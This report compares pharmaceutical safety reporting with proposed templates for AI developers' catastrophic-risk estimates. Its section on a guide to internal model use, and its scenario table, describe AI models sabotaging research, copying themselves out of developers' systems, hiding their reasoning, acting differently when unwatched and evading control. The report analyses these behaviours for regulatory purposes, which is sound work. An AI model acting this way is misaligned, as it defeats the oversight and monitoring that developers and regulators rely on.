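Companies also send regulators periodic benefit-risk reports, which combine individual cases with trial results and estimates of how many people have used the drug. In the EU, a company typically sends one every six months at first and less often later. ICH's format calls for both interval figures, which cover the time since the last report, and cumulative ones, which go back to the beginning. Suppose Linden receives reports of liver injury in people taking L-40:

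| | Reports | Patient-years of use | Reports per 100,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this interval | 60 | 600,000 | 10 |
| This interval | 30 | 100,000 | 30 |
| Cumulative | 90 | 700,000 | 12.9 |

The cumulative rate has risen only from 10 to 12.9, which looks unremarkable, while the rate for the latest interval has tripled. The interval rate alone would also mislead, because a single bad period may be chance. With both rates, a regulator can see that the rate has changed and how unusual the change is.

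A rise in reports about a drug doesn't show that the drug has become more dangerous, because a newspaper article could have prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. The FDA has published its adverse event data daily since August 2025. It warns that the data include many duplicates and unconfirmed reports, that a report does not prove the drug caused the harm, and that the data can't be used to estimate how often a side effect occurs. Decades of work on standard fields and codes have made these reports easy to count, but an unknown share of cases still goes unreported.

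### How far the comparison with AI goes

An endpoint is an outcome that a trial sets out to measure, and blood pressure is a good one. Doctors measure it in the same units everywhere, and long experience links it to strokes and heart attacks, so a regulator knows roughly how much a fall of 9 points reduces those risks. AI developers have some shared tests, though they can still choose different ones. If two developers run the same biology test under the same conditions, an official can compare their scores. But there is no agreed way to convert test scores into estimates of harm. For example, nobody has established how much a higher score on a biology test raises the chance of a biological attack.

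AI risk reporting largely lacks an equivalent of drug trial registration. In many countries, a company has to register a trial publicly, with its main endpoint, around the time the first patient joins. Otherwise the company could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that improved. Companies sometimes switch endpoints anyway, but outsiders can catch them by checking the registry. The frameworks that American state laws require from AI developers don't have to specify in advance the test questions, the number of attempts, or how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. A developer could change any of these after seeing disappointing results, and outsiders might never find out.

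A frozen model snapshot is more constant than any tablet, since every copy is identical and a checksum can confirm it. However, people use the snapshot as part of a product, which is less stable than a medicine. A drug company has to file an update if it wants a new manufacturer for its active ingredient, while an AI developer can change the safeguards, standing instructions or connected tools in an afternoon. Those changes can alter the risk even though the snapshot stays the same.

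CDISC's practice of linking each result to its raw data would transfer well to AI tests. A developer could send the score for each question, the transcript of each attempt and the grading rule, and an official could recalculate the total. The EU Code's requirement for five random samples per test is a small step in this direction. Less can be traced when experts turn test results into a probability. For Alder's 0.4%, a template could store all twelve answers and the rule that the company reports the median, but no formula would explain why one expert answered 0.1% and another 2%.

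Periodic safety reports depend on harm that happens often enough to count. The catastrophes covered by the AI laws are too rare, so an AI version would mostly collect smaller incidents and near misses, with the same uncertainty about how many go unreported. It would also need a standard terminology like MedDRA, which regulators use to classify adverse drug reactions. Doctors had classified diseases long before regulators wanted to count them, but people who work on AI risk still disagree about the categories.

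## Schemas already proposed for AI systems and their risks

The most widely used format for recording AI risk is the model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's uses, performance, biases and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019. Most developers complete model cards voluntarily, so the cards are a good test of what happens when nobody enforces a template.

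### The sections that developers leave blank

Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, gives developers a default model card with headings to complete. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. They found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics in 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of those cards contained nothing substantive about risk, including 52,983 in which the developer had left the template's instructions in place. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described an actual risk, and many of those repeated text from another card.

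A rule against blank sections wouldn't have helped, because the leftover instructions count as text. Either a person has to read the entry, or the field has to require something that instructions can't satisfy, such as a number.

Risk sections became slightly less common as model cards spread. In October 2022, 17% of the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face had one. These figures are weak evidence about leading developers, since anyone can upload a model there, including a slightly modified version of someone else's.

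*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of completion rates on Hugging Face, which found that developers often put training details first and neglected environmental impacts and evaluations. They probably did this because they already knew how they had trained a model, while evaluating it would take extra work.

When developers did write about risk, they concentrated on technical problems such as bias and model limitations. Rao and colleagues compared their cards with a public database of AI incidents and found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of real incidents but got much less attention from developers. They suggest that developers find these harms hard to anticipate because the harms depend on how people behave. Most of the catastrophes in the American state laws also involve somebody misusing a model,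 so developers filling in a free-text box headed "risks" would probably miss many of them.

There is better evidence that short, structured documents help readers. Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 people either a full impact assessment of a proposed AI system or a card summarising its risks and benefits, then asked them to write an email supporting or opposing the system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails, whether they were AI developers, compliance experts or members of the public. However, the researchers were testing their own design, and participants did not have to compare systems.

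Later proposals, including AI Risk Profiles (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) and AI Cards (Golpayegani and colleagues, 2024), added more structure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) groups both with model cards. AI Cards encodes risk documentation in an ontology, which is a taxonomy that also defines how concepts relate to each other. A simple taxonomy lists "biological attack" and "output filter" as separate entries, while an ontology can also record that the filter reduces the risk of an attack and that Alder 3 uses the filter. If a researcher finds a way around the filter, a program can list every model that relies on it.

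The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Wasi and colleagues class it among efforts that mostly describe organisations or produce documents for people to read. They argue that none of these efforts combines several kinds of risk in one machine-readable record.

### A risk manifest for a hiring system

Wasi and colleagues instead propose an "AI risk manifest", a record that would accompany an AI system much as a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components) accompanies a piece of software. They give a full example in JSON, a common format for structured data, for an invented system that helps recruiters sort job applications.

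| Part of the manifest | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| System | name, version 2.3.1, and a code calculated from the model |
| Intended use | helping recruiters, with a person involved in each decision |
| Risk classification | "high risk" in the style of the EU AI Act, because it affects employment |
| Training data | job adverts and past CVs, with known gaps |
| Evaluation | date, a test set of 50,000 cases, accuracy scores |
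| Fairness | a gap of 0.04 by gender, against a limit of 0.05 |
| Energy | 42,000 kilowatt-hours for training, with the hardware used |
| Privacy and security | "medium" risk that outsiders can tell whose data the model was trained on |
| Monitoring | what the company tracks after release; alerts within 24 hours |
| Audit evidence | codes that identify an internal audit and an outside report |

The fairness entry is the most useful for comparison. It has separate fields for the group, the metric, the value and the limit, so software can check that the value (0.04) is below the limit (0.05). The metric is the difference between groups in the share of suitable candidates that the system selects.

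The entry has no field for uncertainty, although the paper's description of the schema includes uncertainty under performance. Suppose the test set contained 2,000 suitable men and 2,000 suitable women, and the system selected about 60% of them. Sampling error alone would be about 0.03 either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.07, and a program reading the manifest would pass a system that might well be over the limit.

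Developers would also choose their own fairness metric and explain the choice. Wasi and colleagues allow this because jurisdictions define fairness differently and because a single compulsory score would encourage companies to optimise for it. Both reasons are sensible, but letting companies choose means they can report figures that can't be compared.

The paper's own examples have a similar problem. A shorter manifest earlier in the paper gives the footprint of training in tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the full one gives it in kilowatt-hours. A program could not compare the two figures without knowing how the electricity was generated. Both manifests are illustrations, though, and Wasi and colleagues want standards bodies to settle the final version.

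The manifest has no entry for the probability of a catastrophe. "High risk" is an EU legal category for certain uses of AI, so a CV-sorting system in that category gets the label whether it is well or badly made. The "medium" rating for privacy risk is closer to a risk estimate but, like "moderate" in an EU Model Report, has no shared definition.

### NIST's draft: one compulsory field

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance for documenting datasets and models. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explain in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that the final version will go to the committee that represents the country in international AI standards work. If that committee and its international counterpart accept it, it could become the basis of an ISO standard. Its use would be voluntary.

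The model template has eight main fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identity is compulsory. A company can fill any field with free text, numbers, links or a mix, and can add its own fields. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing a machine-readable version, but accept free text under broad headings where a company can't structure the information further.

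The template is stricter about where information goes. A company that reports something matching a standard field must put it in that field and leave out anything irrelevant to the field's description. Like the SEC's rule on custom tags, this would make information easier to find, but it wouldn't make companies report more.

To add detail, NIST uses "profiles", which are sets of extra rules that anybody can write for a particular industry, country or type of model. A profile can add fields or make an optional field compulsory, but it can't relax the basic template. The draft includes default profiles for datasets and models, and they are oddly uneven:

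| Item | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier, if outsiders have access | compulsory | recommended |
| Risk analysis, if this or a similar one has publicly documented negative impacts | compulsory | recommended |

A company can leave out anything the profile recommends and still claim to follow it. It could therefore release a model with a record of causing harm, publish no risk analysis, and still conform. The condition also depends on documented harm, so a model that could help cause an unprecedented catastrophe might not meet it.

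NIST defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which leaves out separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Amironesei and Dunietz found no principled way to include these filters without including the rest of the system, and they asked for suggestions. A risk estimate that assumes "current safeguards" depends partly on those filters, but the document that contains the estimate might not describe them.

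Even so, profiles could be very useful to a regulator. New York's AI office, for example, could write one for catastrophic risk. The profile would start from the draft's "Risk and Impact Analyses" field, add a subfield for each scenario, and make probability and horizon compulsory within each. NIST's rules would then make the fields above them compulsory too. Companies could keep using the general template for everything else, and the regulator would only have to define the parts it wants to compare.

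### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Delaney and colleagues, is a guide to the reports that large developers send to regulators about their internal use of AI models. It covers models that misbehave without being told to, for instance by sabotaging research or copying themselves outside the developer's systems, and employees or contractors who misuse or steal a model. For each of these two threats, the developer reports on means, motive and opportunity.

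| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaves | scores on software and AI research tests; ability to hide its reasoning | behaviour when it seems to be unwatched; recorded misbehaviour | permissions, monitoring, security tests |
| Insider misuses model | how much it helps compared with public models | staff vetting, security violations | access controls, number of people at each access level |

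Many of the suggested measures are numbers that could be entered directly into a template's fields. One is the share of software tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete. Another compares the computing power used for experiments designed by people with that used for experiments designed by models. But the first measure lacks a settled definition, according to the guide. Companies would need to agree on how to count and weight the tasks, and on how much human review a model's work can receive and still count as the model's own.

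None of the guide's key indicators is a probability of harm. Its structure suggests a way to calculate one, because a disaster requires means, motive and opportunity. Suppose a company estimates an 80% chance that a model has the means, a 1% chance that it has the motive, and a 5% chance that it gets the opportunity. Multiplying these gives 0.04%, but the result is valid only if each estimate after the first assumes the earlier factors are present. A model that is good at deceiving its monitors has more means and more opportunity, so multiplying three separate estimates could greatly understate the risk.

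The guide instead recommends a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It should show that using the model internally adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. As with other marginal comparisons, the baseline rises when public models become more dangerous.

The rules on evidence are better than those in most of the other formats. Companies should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and put bounds on their uncertainty where they can. If they omit a type of evidence, they should explain why it would be uninformative. For example, the evaluation organisation METR explained in its report that some sabotage tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 were unnecessary because the model wasn't capable enough at acting on its own. With such an explanation, an official can tell whether a test was left out because it wasn't needed,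 which an "N/A" entry in the EU's Model Documentation Form can leave unclear.

The guide produces a document for people to read, and its writers leave the design of standard templates to regulators and industry groups.

### Reporting the tests beneath an estimate

An official who doubts a risk estimate will want to see the test results behind it. STREAM is a standard for reporting one kind of result, from fixed sets of questions that measure whether a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. It consists of 28 criteria in six groups:

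- Threat relevance: what danger the test concerns, which scores would rule it in or out, and an example question
- Test construction: the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model
- Performance: typical scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
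- Baseline: how human experts did on the same test, or another point of comparison
- Interpretation: the company's conclusions, what evidence would change them, and any notable disagreements

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give these to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. They also provide a three-page template for developers. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could score highly by describing a poor test well.

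Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score reports on three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria instead of 28 because some are alternatives to each other. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly met by at least one report, but the reports' best results for a single test were well below that: 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

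The companies could improve their reports considerably by copying one another. Only Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test, but it left out the human scores that the other two provided. However, none of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. The companies gave no example questions, didn't fully explain how they drew out the models' abilities, and didn't specify what result would prove their conclusions wrong.

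All three researchers also worked on STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The reports predate STREAM and are more than a year old, so reporting may have improved since.

Scores on SecureBio's virology test can also mislead when listed in a single column, because the test has been run in two ways. It contains questions about problems in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer to each. SecureBio later recommended having them identify every correct answer, which is harder, and retested o3 and its predecessor, o1.

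| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% |
| Every correct answer (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

The new model looks no more capable than the old one in OpenAI's figures, but clearly better in SecureBio's. OpenAI may have used a version of the test that was too easy to separate the two models, and it also used an early, slightly different set of questions. A template with a single "virology test score" field would accept both 59% and 44% for o3. It also needs fields for the test version and answer format, and software should compare two scores only when both fields match.

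### Where would Alder's 0.4% go?

Alder estimated a 0.4% chance that a biological attack would kill more than 50 people within twelve months of release. The estimate is a useful test of these proposals because its one sentence includes most of what a regulator needs.

| | Risk manifest | NIST default profile | Internal-use guide | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | version and identifying code | version recommended | riskiest internal model | exact version tested |
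| Scenario | threat models; none in the examples | one subfield per risk, if the company chooses | two routes to harm | threat described for each test |
| Probability of catastrophe | no field | no field | no field | no field |
| Uncertainty | in the description, not the examples | optional, for test results | recommended, with bounds | included, with number of runs |
| Safeguards assumed | security controls listed | separate filters out of scope | permissions, access and monitoring | those active during the test |
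| Evidence links | codes for audit reports | links to dataset documents | technical annex | conclusions tied to test results |
| Version history | current version only | document version compulsory, change log optional | updates within 14 days of a major change, and quarterly | none |
| Automatic validation | intended, but no rules given | none | none | none; people score reports |

None of the four schemas has a field for the probability of a catastrophic outcome. Alder could put its sentence in NIST's field for risk analysis, but a person would have to find and interpret it, as in an ordinary report. Under STREAM, the sentence could appear among the company's overall conclusions. The internal-use guide covers a different risk, since Alder's estimate concerns attacks by people outside the company after release. In the risk manifest, Alder would need to add its own field, which no other company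 would use.

The omission partly reflects what the schemas are for. The manifest and the NIST template have to work for ordinary products, and most of their users will never need to estimate the chance of mass deaths. STREAM covers evidence and leaves the overall judgement to the company. A regulator could use a NIST profile for the estimate and STREAM for the tests behind it, but it would have to write the missing central field itself.

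### Do standards favour large firms?

Critics often object that standards of this kind help large companies, because a company with a legal department can absorb the cost of new forms and audits more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that standards have kept smaller competitors out of markets when dominant companies controlled the standards or when following them required expensive proprietary software.

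They reply that small companies already suffer more from having no standard. A start-up that sells in Europe, the United States and Asia has to describe the same product in several ways. With a shared manifest, it could do most of the work once, and free software would cut the cost of producing the file to almost nothing. NIST offers some support for this. It received strong indications from many stakeholders, especially in industry, that standard documentation would take less time and expertise to write and read.

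The reply works for companies that operate in several countries, if regulators accept the manifest in place of their own forms. A company that sells in one country has no duplicate paperwork to eliminate, and if regulators keep their existing forms, every company has one more document to complete. Free software can put a fairness score into the right field, but that is the cheapest part of the job. Somebody still has to run the test and possibly pay an auditor to check it.

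This objection mostly does not apply to catastrophic risk, because the American duties cover only large developers. The EU's duties depend on the model rather than the company's revenue, so a small developer could face them, though it could report in less detail.

A more serious concern is that large companies will control the standard. Wasi and colleagues expect government buyers to start requiring manifests within one to two years, and the big cloud providers to agree on a single format within about three years. They name Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the providers that would build it into their services. Two of these companies also develop frontier models, and all three sell access to other companies' models. If they set the format among themselves, they could choose fields that suit their own safety frameworks, and a regulator would then have to compare companies using fields that some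 of those companies had chosen. A regulator can reduce this risk by defining the important fields before the industry settles on its own.

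## The fields a comparable risk estimate needs

A regulator that adds a field for the probability of a catastrophe also has to add fields for the conditions behind that probability. Alder's sentence about biological attacks filled seven fields, but an official needs about thirteen to compare such an estimate with another company's.

| Field | Permitted values | Comparison that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
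| Model snapshot | identifier of one frozen version | two releases under the same product name |
| Scenario code | one term from a published list | biological attacks against weapons misuse of every kind |
| Outcome threshold | a number, with "at least" or "more than", per incident or per year | 50 deaths against 1,000 |
| Unit of harm | deaths, deaths and serious injuries, or money | casualties against dollars |
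| Total or added risk | "total", or "added" with a named baseline | all attacks that use the model against those it made possible |
| Horizon | start date and length | one year against five |
| Deployment assumed | internal, vetted customers, public access or open weights | a model for a few partners against one that anybody can download |
| Safeguards | "off" or "as deployed" | risk before protection against risk after it |
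| Central value and range | probability, type of average, lower and upper limits | a median against a mean |
| Method | one term from a published list | a step-by-step calculation against a show of hands |
| Evidence links | identifiers of test results and expert answers | estimates that rest on different versions of a test |
| Assessor | own staff, paid outsiders or independent outsiders, and how many | a company's view of itself against an outsider's view |
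| Access level | public, regulator or named officials, for each field | a complete record against one with parts removed |

All thirteen fields should be compulsory, because the probability can be read in several ways if even one condition is blank. A developer with no estimate would still identify the model and the scenario, then choose a reason for the gap from a short list, such as "not assessed" or "evidence too weak". This avoids the ambiguity of "N/A" in the EU's Model Documentation Form.

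### The model and the scenario

In the European Commission's Code of Practice, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, which can differ in their tools, extra training or safeguards. That makes sense for managing risk, but an estimate for all the versions together can't be lower than an estimate for any one of them. The snapshot field should therefore hold a single version, and a developer with several on the market should file a record for at least the riskiest.

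The scenario code is harder to design because it has to work under laws that define the harm differently. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are easy to cover together because they share a definition, which sets thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident and lists what the model must have done.

The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale to the products and companies that depend on the model. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, a sum of money or a list of model behaviours.

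The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Despite their similar names, these risks don't exactly match those on the American list. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a model to write malware but directs the attack itself, the attack falls under the EU's cyber risk but apparently outside California's definition.

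A single code for "cyber" would therefore mix events that SB 53 covers with events that it doesn't. To serve all three laws, the list has to be fine enough for each code to fall clearly inside or outside each definition. Part of such a list might look like this:

| Invented code | Event | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code's named risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| bio-attack | someone uses the model's expert-level help to make or release a biological weapon | covered | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
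| bio-accident | a pathogen escapes from legitimate research that the model assisted | not covered | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| cyber-assisted | people direct a large cyberattack with the model's help | apparently not covered | cyber offence |
| cyber-autonomous | the model carries out a large cyberattack without meaningful oversight | covered | cyber offence |
| control-evasion | the model evades its developer's or user's control | covered | loss of control |
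| crime-autonomous | the model commits theft or extortion without meaningful oversight | covered | none, though a developer may identify it as a further risk |
| manipulation | someone uses the model to distort the beliefs of a large population | not covered | harmful manipulation |

The codes describe only the kind of event. The event's size belongs in the threshold field, so that a Californian official can select records that use the statutory limits and an official in Brussels can see records for events of any size. SB 53 also excludes some activities, such as lawful activity of the federal government, and a yes-or-no entry for each code could record whether the estimate omits those activities too.

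An official who wants one figure for everything SB 53 covers can't simply add the estimates filed under each code. Suppose a company files 0.3% for a biological attack and 0.2% for an autonomous cyberattack, with the same threshold and horizon. The chance that at least one happens is between 0.3% and 0.5%, depending on how likely it is that both happen.

### Counting the harm

A $1 billion threshold could apply to a single incident or to a year's total losses. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, modelled the extra cybercrime that AI might cause and compared the annual total with SB 53's $1 billion limit. They warn that the comparison is only a rough guide, because the law concerns a single incident and most of their total comes from many small attacks. A thousand thefts of $2 million in one year would total $2 billion, but each would be far below the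 legal limit. The threshold field therefore has to show whether the number applies to each incident or to the whole year.

It also needs the words "at least" or "more than", although at the state laws' limit of 50 the difference is a single casualty.

There is no agreement on whether to measure catastrophes in deaths or in money. Anterola and colleagues use dollars for cyberattacks and casualties for biological attacks. They chose not to convert casualties into dollars using the "value of a statistical life", which governments use to weigh safety spending, because the conversion rate is disputed. A template can avoid this dispute by requiring each developer to state its unit. To match SB 53 exactly, a developer would report an estimate for an event that exceeds either the law's casualty threshold or its property-damage threshold.

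An estimate in US dollars also needs to define which losses it counts. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. Two developers who start from different figures could report very different harm from the same attacks.

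### Total or added risk

Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance of a biological attack in which somebody uses its model, and a 0.7% chance that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with other tools. The company could report a total risk of 1%, an added risk of 0.3 percentage points, or an increase of about 43% over the 0.7% baseline. All three figures describe the same belief, so the field has to specify which one the company is giving, and the template should accept added risk only as a difference in percentage points.

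The developer must also name the baseline against which it measures added risk. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk compares a model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats compares it with the tools available in 2021. A third company might compare the same model with the public models on sale today, and would probably report a smaller added risk.

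Some scenarios have no ordinary baseline to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is true of loss of control, which cannot happen without AI. The template could accept only "total" for the codes for those scenarios.

AI can also help defenders, and an added-risk figure may or may not account for this. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year, assuming no benefit to defenders. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the harm from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. The baseline entry should therefore include a choice between gross (ignoring benefits to defenders) and net (subtracting them).

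### Converting one estimate into another's terms

Two invented developers, Aspen and Beech, report the risk of biological attacks. Aspen estimates a 2% chance over five years of an attack that kills 50 or more people. Beech estimates a 0.5% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 or more. Aspen's number is four times as large, but it covers a longer period and includes smaller attacks, both of which raise the probability.

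The periods are easier to reconcile. If Aspen's risk is the same every year, its chance of getting through one year without an attack, multiplied by itself five times over, must come to 98%. Its annual risk is therefore:

1 − 0.98^(1/5) ≈ 0.0040, or 0.40% a year

Dividing a five-year risk of 2% by five gives almost the correct annual risk, but this method is inaccurate for larger risks. A 60% risk over five years is about 16.7% a year, while division gives 12%.

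An official can now rank the two companies. An attack that kills 1,000 people also counts as one that kills 50 or more, so Beech's annual risk of 50 or more deaths must be at least 0.5%, which is above Aspen's 0.40%.

To find out how much riskier Beech's model is, the official has to assume how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. One simple assumption is a power law:

chance of 1,000 or more deaths = chance of 50 or more deaths × (50 ÷ 1,000)^exponent

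An attack that is ten times as deadly is ten times as rare if the exponent is 1, but only about three times as rare if it is 0.5.

| Annual risk | Aspen | Beech |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more deaths | 0.40% | at least 0.5% |
| 1,000 or more deaths, exponent 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 or more deaths, exponent 1 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

The choice of exponent alone changes Aspen's converted figure more than fourfold, so Beech's risk is either about 5.5 or about 25 times Aspen's. If Beech had filed 0.05%, which company looked riskier would have depended on the exponent.

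Both exponents are illustrative, and there is no record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks from which to calculate a better one. Using one exponent for every developer would make the conversions consistent but not necessarily right. A regulator would do better to ask every developer for probabilities at the same few thresholds, such as 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. Nobody would then need to convert anything, and each developer would have to supply its own view of how severe attacks might be.

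The assumption that annual risk is constant may also be wrong. Aspen might expect most of the danger soon after release, before governments and laboratories adapt. If all of it fell in the first year, Aspen's risk for that year would be 2%, and the official could no longer be sure which company's risk was higher. A long horizon also suits a product poorly if its maker may withdraw it after 18 months. Asking every developer to estimate risk over the first twelve months would solve most of these problems, and a developer could add a longer horizon in a second record.

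### Who can use the model, and with what protection

The same model snapshot can carry very different risks depending on who has access to it. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because anyone can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

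Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9) to bring the researchers' $67.9 billion figure down to $1 billion. The researchers assumed the multipliers for particular kinds of access, so the exact percentage is not reliable. It still indicates how far two honest estimates for the same snapshot could differ if one assumed public access and the other assumed access for a few vetted customers.

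The deployment field has to allow "internal" as a value because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release. The safeguards field can be misleading for internal models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the filters applied to public products. A company could truthfully enter "as deployed" in the safeguards field for such a version when hardly any safeguards are in place, so an official has to read the two fields together.

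Developers should file one record with safeguards off and one with safeguards as deployed. The difference between the two risk estimates is the company's estimate of how much its safeguards reduce risk. Separate records also distinguish a model that is low-risk even without safeguards from one that is low-risk only because of its filters and would become dangerous if stolen.

### The number and where it came from

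If five experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 4.4%, their median is 0.2% and their mean is 1%. A company that reports the mean will look five times as risky as one that reports the median of the same answers, so the field has to include the type of average.

Real estimates can be just as lopsided. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method from their companion paper to nine kinds of cyberattack. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they combined the answers of nine human experts into a distribution of possible annual losses. A minority of very high values pulled the mean above the 75th percentile.

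Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay within that range. A template could use the same format. If a company reports "0.5% to 6%" without a level of confidence, readers can't tell whether it is 50% or 95% sure that the truth lies in that range.

The method field needs a separate term for estimates made by AI. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play the part of five cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures as with the model's. If one filing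 used human experts and another used a language model, but both gave the method as "expert judgement", an official would probably attribute the difference to the AI products being assessed.

In two of the nine scenarios, the results suggested that AI made attackers less dangerous. This was partly because the language model simulating the experts predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But it also gave narrower, more even ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. An official who saw only the averages would have missed the effect of the ranges.

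The assessor field can use the Code's definition of "independent external", which means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. The field should also include the number of assessors. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine. One gave an estimate a third the size of the baseline figure the researchers had supplied, perhaps because the expert overlooked it. Another gave the same answer whether the AI could solve easy tasks or hard ones. Averaging hides odd answers like these, so the evidence links should lead to each expert's answers as well as to test results.

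The links also have to lead to the test settings. In one test, AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues calculate that, with so few attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Results also improve by up to 59% when testers let a model process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in an earlier report and six of ten in a later one. An estimate that cites "the network attack test" without the date and the token limit could be based on either result.

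### Aspen's record as data

Here is Aspen's complete record in JSON. The company and every value are invented.

```json
{
  "model_snapshot": "aspen-2-2026-08-03",
  "scenario": "bio-attack",
  "outcome_threshold": {"at_least": 50, "counted_per": "incident"},
  "harm_unit": "deaths",
  "risk_type": "total",
  "horizon": {"start": "2026-09-01", "years": 5},
  "deployment": "public access",
  "safeguards": "as deployed",
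  "probability": {"median": 0.02, "low": 0.005, "high": 0.06, "confidence": 0.9},
  "method": "human expert judgement",
  "evidence": ["virology-test-0412", "expert-answers-0077"],
  "assessor": {"type": "own staff", "number": 9},
  "access": {"default": "public", "evidence": "regulator"}
}
```

A person can read the record in a minute, and a program could compare it with Beech's and list every condition on which they differ. In practice, the record would also need an identifier and a link to the record it replaces.

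Some of the entries may lead readers to ask questions they would not have asked from Aspen's sentence alone. The nine assessors all work for Aspen, and the upper limit is three times the median. The estimate also covers attacks that might have happened without the model, so it is a figure for total risk. If Beech's figure is for added risk, the gap between the companies may be wider than it appeared after the conversion, because Beech's total risk must be at least as high as its added risk.

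### Can anybody fill in the fields?

Researchers have published few quantitative models of AI risk, and none were written with this template. Those models are still a fair test of which fields a developer could fill in today.

| Field | Murray and colleagues, cyber | Anterola and colleagues, cyber | Anterola and colleagues, biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | a composite of two products | Mythos Preview's level of ability | none |
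| Scenario | nine, by attacker, target and type of attack | ten types of attack | several, from novices to state programmes |
| Unit | US dollars | US dollars | casualties |
| Total or added | both | added | no figure |
| Horizon | one year | one year | one year |
| Deployment and safeguards | attackers have unrestricted access | several kinds of access | no figure |
| Central value | average annual loss | average annual loss | no figure |
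| Range | yes | only for the starting figure and some variations | none |
| Method | human and simulated experts | researchers' own assumptions | not applied |

The conditions are mostly easy to fill in. Both teams chose a unit, a time horizon and an assumption about access. Murray and colleagues' methodology also offers a systematic way to write scenario codes by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their example lists produced 560 combinations. They narrowed these down by removing implausible ones and choosing those where AI was likely to matter most.

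The snapshot was a problem because Murray and colleagues represented the best AI of late 2025 with scores from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one hacking benchmark and OpenAI's o3 on another. That was reasonable for studying cybercrime in general, but no company sells a model with that combination of scores. A developer would have to run both benchmarks on its own snapshot.

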